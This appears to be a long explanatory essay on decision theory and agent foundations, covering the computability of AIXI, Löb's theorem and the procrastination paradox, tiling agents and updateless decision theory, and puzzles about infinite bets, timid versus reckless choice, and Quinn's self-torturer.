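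Near-optimal policies can also be easier to compute. To act optimally, an agent must know which of two actions is worth more. If their values are equal, increasingly accurate estimates may never show that they are. A near-optimal agent needs to know each value only to within a small error. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that a program can compute a near-optimal policy for an agent that knows its environment, if the discounting is computable and the environment's percepts never run out. For an optimal policy, the paper shows only that a program can eventually settle on the right action, without indicating when its answer is final.

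This advantage doesn't fully carry over to AIXI, which has to weigh all environments. No program can compute an optimal policy for AIXI, whichever programming language one uses to measure simplicity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that for at least one language, no program can compute even a policy within 1/9 of the best. The proof constructs an environment in which the better of two actions depends on whether a search that may run forever ever succeeds. The language gives this environment so much weight that any policy within 1/9 of the best must choose the right action, which no program can do in every case. Because the proof uses a specially chosen language, it doesn't rule out computable near-optimal policies for other languages.

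Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. They also point out that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it can't represent a world that contains itself or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

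## Can an agent rely on an endless line of successors?

AIXI assumes it will keep maximising expected utility at every later step. An agent that is part of the world can't assume this, because someone else or the agent itself might change its program. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study an agent that treats its later versions as part of its environment and must work out whether they will behave well.

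The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. It takes an alternative only if the component supplies a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A computer can check the proof mechanically, so the agent doesn't have to trust the component that found it. Each action also determines which program the agent will run next, which may be its current one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a similar design, in which a program rewrites any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

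### A line with a last agent

Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button. A press on any day is worth 1, and no press is worth 0. A different agent is on duty each day, and all of them run the same program. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. The delayed button was worth more the longer the agent waited, but here pressing at once is already an optimal policy.

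If there are only three agents, the third has nobody to leave the task to, so let the program tell the last agent simply to press the button. The second agent can prove from the program that the third will press it, so it leaves the button alone, and so does the first. The third agent presses it on the third day. The same would happen with a million agents. The earlier agents' predictions come true because the last agent presses the button regardless of what anyone has proved.

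### The procrastination paradox

In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox (2013), there is no last agent. Each agent has a successor in exactly the same situation, and reasons as follows:

1. If today's agent leaves the button alone, tomorrow's agent will face the same choice with the same program.
2. Under that program, tomorrow's agent will press the button unless it has proved that a later agent will.
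3. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
4. So either tomorrow's agent or a later one will press the button.
5. Today's agent can therefore leave the button alone.

Each day's agent can make the same argument, so nobody ever presses the button. The first two steps follow from the program. Step 3 requires self-trust, because tomorrow's agent uses the same proof system as today's, so an agent that trusts its successor's proofs is trusting its own. Every agent therefore proves the false statement that someone will press the button, and none of them discovers the error because there are always infinitely many agents still to come.

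Giving each agent a different proof system doesn't help. Suppose a computer program generates an endless list of systems, and each includes the assumption that whatever the next one proves is true. The argument still works, so every system on the list proves the false statement that someone will press the button.

### Löb's theorem

An ordinary mathematical system can't justify step 3. Here a system is a set of axioms and rules, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S. So it can show that its proofs of S are trustworthy only if it can prove S anyway.

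The proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Suppose the system has already proved that if S is provable, then S is true. Let L be the statement "if L is provable, then S is true". If L is provable, then the system can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with L gives a proof of S, so by the initial assumption S is true. This shows that if L is provable, then S is true, which is L itself. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it can prove L and therefore S.

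Now let S be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then it is true" just means that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent with such a system could prove that any action was at least as good as its fallback, so it might approve a disastrous one.

An agent that uses ZFC avoids this but has the opposite difficulty. Suppose it considers moving its program to a faster computer. The agent can prove that the new version will keep to its fallback unless the new version has a proof that departing from it is at least as good. But the agent can't prove that everything the new version proves is true, so it can't approve the move by this argument. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

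Gödel machines face the same obstacle, as Fallenstein and Soares point out. They also have a stranger problem. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than keeping its current code, but it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If the system is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so a machine that kept its current code might happen to approve the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite would be better.

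The Löbian obstacle is useful in the button problem. An agent that uses ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button, which is its fallback action. A good repair has to let an agent approve the faster computer without letting it put off the task forever.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that can read each other's code and that cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. If "both programs cooperate" is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the theorem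 to reasoners with limited memory and speed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to show that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search for proofs that are long enough.

In that case the proof makes its own conclusion true, because each program cooperates when it finds the proof. In the button problem a proof has the opposite effect, because each agent doesn't press the button if it can prove that someone will press it later.

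### Successors with weaker proof systems

The simplest repair uses a series of proof systems. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be ZFC with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements, the current agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

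This avoids the paradox by bringing back a last agent. In the button problem, agents that use T₇ down to T₁ can leave the button alone for seven days, and on the eighth day the agent that uses T₀ presses it. But each successor must accept less mathematics than the one before, which is odd for agents that are supposed to improve. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also describes this loss of strength as undesirable.

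Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the end of the line of successors. One could also combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single system. An agent using it can approve a successor that uses any Tₙ, but that successor's line can continue for only n more replacements.

### Trusting only some kinds of proof

In 2013, Fallenstein found a way for the line of successors to continue forever by restricting what the agents trust. The construction uses an endless sequence of proof systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next one's proofs are right when they are about statements of the form "for every number n, this holds", where a computer can check each case. "For every n, the AI does not destroy the world by day n" has this form if the environment is computable.

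If a claim about every day is false, it fails on some particular day, and a computer can check that day. "Someone will press the button on some day" doesn't have this form, because no particular day could refute it. The construction therefore lets an agent trust its successors' proofs that they will always avoid something, but not their proofs that they will eventually do something.

Discounting can bring other goals into the permitted form. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are multiplied by weights with a finite sum. Suppose the weights for successive days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on the day someone first presses the button and 0 on every other day. Pressing on day 1 is worth 1/2. If waiting were worth as much, the weighted rewards so far plus the weights of all remaining days would add up to at least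 1/2 after every later day. If nobody presses on the first two days, this total is 1/4 after day 2. If someone first presses on day 2, it is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 after day 3. The claim that waiting is as good as pressing therefore fails by day 3.

This works because events in the distant future can make only a small difference, which is also why discounting often guarantees an optimal policy. But it requires the agent to care when someone presses the button, and an agent that doesn't care still can't trust its successors to press it.

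### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be confident in a successor's reasoning without proving that it is right. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, but it can't always be certain of the exact value.

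Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox arises in this system in almost the same form. In a simplified version, let qₙ be the probability that agent n or a later agent presses the button. If agent n waits, qₙ must equal qₙ₊₁. If every agent waits, all the q's must be equal, but they can all be 1 or all be 0. Each agent can be certain that someone will press the button because the next agent is equally certain. With only three agents this can't happen, because the probability for agent 3 depends only on what agent 3 does.

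If every q is 1 although each agent has probability 0 of pressing, countable additivity fails, as it does in de Finetti's lottery. Requiring countable additivity would rule this out. But an agent that satisfied it for all statements of arithmetic, and was certain of simple sums, would have to be certain of every arithmetical truth, and no computer program can be.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing power. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain that ordinary Dutch book arguments assume a bookmaker who knows all the logical consequences of the agent's beliefs. An agent that hasn't had time to work them out will lose to this bookmaker. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit, and a strategy that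 takes too much computation doesn't count as easy.

The method has useful properties for agents that reason about themselves, but it doesn't yet solve the problem of successors. An agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. At any time, it assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a full description of its own beliefs is too long to be one of those statements. Demski and Martín Soto added further conditions in 2023 so that an agent could use the method to make decisions, but they didn't prove a theorem about trust in successors.

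### Tiling agents

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time, so they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor. Some decision theories don't tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks you for $10. After tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But after heads, paying only loses you $10, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to reprogram itself before the toss so that it would pay.

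Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends paying because the agent would have wanted to commit to that before learning anything. An agent that follows the theory seems to have no reason to reprogram itself, but the 2024 essay *In defense of open-minded UDT* described this as only a conjecture, and a commenter thought it was probably false.

Demski and colleagues have since proved several versions of the conjecture under explicit assumptions. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses a whole policy at once. If a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

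This result is easy to prove because the agent decides in advance what all its later versions will do. An agent that could do this would already be as capable as its successors. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, since that would have required them to be world-class players themselves, but they knew from its program that it would try to win. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued that a theory of trust should cover cases like this, in which one agent relies on another whose exact actions it can't predict.

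A second version of updateless decision theory chooses one action at a time, which allows for this kind of uncertainty but can cause coordination problems. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It may therefore choose red both times, although it would do better to reprogram itself to choose green.

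The main theorem assumes that such problems don't arise, that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent knows its own decision rule. It also assumes that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best combination of choices. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict exactly what it will do.

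*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about later choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most some amount, the advantage it sees in modifying itself is at most that amount. With suitable learning and further conditions on the choices, this apparent advantage shrinks to zero on average. But an average can approach zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. For example, mistakes of size 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would total 100 in the first 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round. This would be a serious weakness if a single bad modification could be permanent.

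Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional conditions on logical induction would lead to a more realistic theorem. One such condition is that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even for quantities the agent hasn't yet studied in detail. In *Coherent Care*, Demski describes work towards the next tiling theorem and notes a drawback of updateless decision theory, that someone has to supply the agent's initial probabilities.

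These theorems concern whether an agent wants to change its successors, not whether its successors will achieve its goals. The agents in the procrastination paradox also leave their successors unchanged, yet none of them ever presses the button. Demski and colleagues expect that any realistic theorem about learning agents will have to restrict self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether an endless chain of modifications is a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

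Adding supervisors doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower in which each supervisor checks the one below, and each can run any program and modify itself. Under certain conditions on these modifications, no general procedure can determine whether a supervisor's verdict will still be correct after its next modification. The same problem arises at every level of the tower. The result doesn't rule out verifying a particular system, but no method works for all of them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

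## Do agents with finite limits escape these problems?

The procrastination paradox needs an endless line of agents, but any line that someone could build would probably end. A similar point applies to every other failure. A real agent has finite memory, works at finite speed and can affect only a finite region, so it may seem that it never has to deal with an infinite set.

### The argument from physics

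A computer stores information by being in one of several distinguishable physical states. According to *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), a bounded physical system has only finitely many such states, and a computer can't have more memory states than that. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) derive a limit on the number of memory states from the Bekenstein bound, which restricts how much entropy a region of a given size and energy can contain. The natural logarithm of this number can be at most about π times the computer's diameter times its energy, in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. A computer one metre across with a mass of one kilogram could therefore store at most about 10⁴³ bits.

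Some puzzles also require infinitely many steps in a finite time, as when Satan makes his offers at ever shorter intervals. General relativity seems to permit something similar in some curved spacetimes, where a computer could run for an infinite time by its own clock while an observer waits a finite time for the result. Borsten and Kim show that quantum effects prevent this in the cases they study. The maximum speed-up grows exponentially with the observer's waiting time and with the energies the observer can survive, but it is always finite. Their argument doesn't cover an observer made purely of information, which could be transmitted at the speed of light.

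If an agent has finitely many memory states, actions and percepts, and doesn't randomise, it has finitely many policies, so one of them is best. Suppose an agent with ten bits of memory, and so 1,024 memory states, faces the undiscounted button, which pays 1 − 1/t when pressed at step t. The agent observes nothing new while it waits, so if it hasn't pressed by step 1,024, it must return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever without pressing. Its best policy is to count to 1,024 and then press, which pays about 0.999.

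If the agent can randomise, it can do as well without any memory by pressing with the same small probability at every step. A probability of 0.01 gives an expected value of about 0.953, and 0.0001 gives about 0.9991. Smaller probabilities are always better, except for 0, so there is again no best policy. The argument from physics therefore works only if every part of the agent is finite, including the number of settings on its randomising device.

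The physics is also open to dispute. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) points out that "entropy" has several meanings and that it is unclear where the Bekenstein bound applies. *Universe creation on a computer* objects that a limit on entropy doesn't imply a finite number of states and that a system with infinitely many states could store unlimited information. But a computer can use only states that it can reliably tell apart, so the objection succeeds only if infinitely many states are distinguishable.

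### Infinite problems for finite agents

Arntzenius and colleagues call restricting decision theory to finite cases a "craven line of retreat". They object that the restriction seems ad hoc and would accept it only as a last resort. A finite agent may also need a theory of infinite cases for more specific reasons.

An agent with finite memory can still have beliefs about infinitely many possibilities. The rule "give each positive whole number n a probability of 1/2ⁿ" takes little memory to store, but it covers infinitely many numbers. An agent could avoid such beliefs if it were certain that only finitely many things could happen before the universe runs down, but it would then have to give probability 0 to every physical theory that implies otherwise. That is hard to justify while physicists still disagree. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*,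 accept that even infinite payoffs are possible, given what we know of cosmology.

This doesn't bring back every failure. An agent with a finite lifetime can't accept all of McGee's bets one by one, but it can own what it believes to be a St Petersburg ticket, or have a credence that it knows will fall.

An agent can also care about more than it can affect. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that mainstream cosmology suggests space is infinite, and holds that a moral theory should cover infinite worlds either way. Someone who can save only five people may still have to compare two worlds that each contain infinitely many others.

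Finally, people often design finite systems to approximate an infinite model, as with algorithms that approximate AIXI. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2020) defends infinite models of finite machines. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has unlimited memory, and some writers have argued that a model with a fixed number of states is more realistic. The paper replies that even this model allows inputs of any length and unlimited running time, and that with limits on those too, it would be no more powerful than a look-up table. On this view, a good model leaves out physical limits and treats them separately. That is reasonable for studying what a machine can compute, but risky if the infinite model leads to bad decisions. If a method waits forever to press a button, a real system may do worse the more closely it approximates that method.

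### Large finite versions

One can test how much a failure depends on infinity by truncation, which replaces the infinite problem with a large finite version.

Some of these problems disappear in finite cases. In Satan's bets on a random planet, bet n pays Gabriel 1/2ⁿ dollars unless God chooses planet n, in which case Gabriel loses $2. If there are a million equally likely planets, the possible $2 loss lowers the expected value of each bet by $0.000002. Gabriel accepts bet 18, whose expected gain is about $0.0000038, but refuses bet 19, whose expected gain is only about $0.0000019, and every later bet. The 18 bets he accepts have a total expected value of about $0.99996. He loses money only if God chooses one of the first 18 planets, a chance of 18 in a million. He would accept 28 bets with a billion planets and 38 with a trillion, so his chance of losing shrinks as the number of planets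 grows.

An agent who can take only finitely many bets still faces a weaker form of McGee's book. The first 20 bets together have an expected value of almost $2. But the agent loses $1 with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁹, or 524,287 times in 524,288, wins $3,145,725 with probability 1/2²⁰, and breaks even with the same probability. The loss isn't certain, so the bets don't refute the rule of maximising expected utility, but few people would expect to benefit from following it here.

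A common defence of maximising expected value is that it pays off in the long run. An agent would have to play these 20 bets about 727,000 times to have an even chance of winning the prize at least once, and with 40 bets, about 760 billion times. So a finite agent is less able to rely on the long run, even though its finite lifetime protects it from the full book.

The two friends with lottery tickets A and B are in a similar position if no ticket can be worth more than $1,048,576. Each friend pays a cent to exchange unless their own ticket is worth that maximum. About 99.9% of the time, both pay and they lose two cents together. Otherwise one refuses, the other pays, and they gain $524,288, less a cent. They are right to expect a profit, but almost all of it depends on one of them refusing, which has a probability of about 1 in 940.

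In other cases the answer depends on where the limit is. If the agent with the undiscounted button has a deadline, it should press the button at the deadline. With a deadline of 100 it should press at step 100 for a payoff of 0.99, and with a deadline of one million it should wait until step one million. If it thinks the deadline is 1,000 but the deadline is actually 100, it will get nothing.

The kind of limit matters too. Suppose there is no fixed deadline, but the button has a 1% chance of breaking after each step. The button then lasts 100 steps on average. The 1% risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent should press at step 10 or 11 rather than step 100.

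| Case | Finite version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel's credence in an odd number is sure to fall | Finitely many planets | Vanishes, because some odd planets don't fit into his three-number sets |
| An agent is indifferent to an act that pays 1/n if ticket n wins | Finitely many tickets | The agent prefers the act, but by less and less as tickets are added |
| The St Petersburg gamble has no finite value | At most n tosses | Its value is n |
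| Two players each try to name the larger integer | A highest permitted number | Both name that number |
| Each agent leaves a button to the next | A last agent | Only the last agent presses it |
| Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered people are happy | The first n people | The worlds tie if n is even, and the odd world is better if n is odd |

The method in *Evaluating the Infinite* resembles truncation at an infinite number, ω. It uses the transfer principle, which says that every first-order statement true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. For example, the sum of the first n whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2 for every finite n, so the infinite sum 1 + 2 + 3 + … is ω(ω + 1)/2. A comparison can be stable even if the totals depend on the choice of ultrafilter, as they do for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. Adding 7 to one term of that sum raises every running total from that point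 on by 7, so the infinite total rises by 7 whichever ultrafilter is chosen.

### Trading certainty for a larger prize

Some of these problems arise without an infinite set. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 10-year ticket that works with probability 0.999, then a 100-year ticket that works with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and so on. Each trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. But after 50,000 trades, your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

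If you refuse one of these trades however large the new prize is, Beckstead and Thomas call you timid. If you prefer the last ticket to the first, you are reckless, because you would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. The only other possibility is to prefer each ticket to the one before it but not the last to the first, which violates transitivity.

Slight reductions can take the probability below any positive number, so an agent can't avoid the choice by finding a probability they never pass. The sequence 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on never passes 0.5, but once the probability is close enough to 0.5, one slight reduction takes it to exactly 0.5 and another takes it lower. The probabilities from any positive number p up to 1 form a compact set, which implies that finitely many slight reductions are enough to get from 1 to p. Compactness helps to guarantee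 a best option in other problems, but here it ensures that the devil needs only finitely many trades.

An agent that maximises expected value is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. These results use only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so excluding the St Petersburg gamble doesn't avoid them.

Suppose a timid theory holds that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Now suppose we change the first plan so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This seems much better. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by 10 and reducing the smaller by one, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final plan must be better than the original, which contradicts the theory.

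A reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are very confident, but not certain, that infinite payoffs are impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build a utopia or to look for an infinite payoff. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue as long as any doubt remains. Reckless agents also violate dominance, but only in gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

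An agent that suspects a reckless theory is right may have to be reckless too. Suppose it treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, and its utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the theories it takes seriously. If one of these functions has no upper limit and the theories agree that larger prizes are better, the sum has no upper limit either, however small that theory's weight. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that one could take this as an objection to handling uncertainty about values this way.

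One could object that physical limits prevent anyone from providing 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life, but the devil could offer smaller gains. If each trade adds 0.2% to the number of years and reduces the probability by 0.1%, then 13,809 trades turn one certain year into a one-in-a-million chance of about 960 billion years. An agent that maximises expected years of life would accept every trade. But refusing these trades is easier to defend than refusing a tenfold gain, so physical limits do make timidity more plausible.

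### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer resembles Satan's Apple but has finitely many steps. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) describes the puzzle, in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each move seems worthwhile. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million, but he is in so much pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off.

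Like Eve, he can ruin himself by accepting offers that each seem good. But his preferences contain a cycle, since he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Because of this cycle, he has no best setting, although there are only 1,001. Eve's preferences contain no cycle, and she has no best selection because she has infinitely many selections to choose from.

One reply to Quinn's puzzle is to deny the cycle. If each setting has a definite value that takes account of both money and pain, and setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, at least one move must make the self-torturer worse off, even if he doesn't notice. There would then be a best setting. White rejects this reply because it seems reasonable to take the extra $10,000 in a single choice between any two adjacent settings. Even if the reply works for the self-torturer, it can't help Eve, because no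 single piece makes her worse off.

The self-torturer also has a last move, so he can reason backwards. Suppose that refusing a move ends the arrangement, and that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are at most 200 apart and the lower one otherwise. From any setting between 800 and 999, he would continue to 1,000. At 799 he would stop, because he foresees that another move would lead him to 1,000, which is 201 settings higher. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 598, 397 or 196. If he starts at 0, he therefore stops at 196 with $1.96 million. But if the device went up to 1,100, he would stop at 95, so his decision depends on settings he will never reach. Eve can't reason backwards because there is no last piece.

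Quinn says the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who makes no plan and goes all the way to 1,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the man's whole series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is, because the series defeats his vague goal of living without much pain. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this kind of separate rule for sequences of choices.

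White proposes that the self-torturer should be guided by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. This resembles Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which Eve can still take every piece by switching plans at each offer. The self-torturer, however, can't keep switching plans forever. He will eventually reach a setting beyond which no reasonable plan would take him, though it may be hard to say which one.
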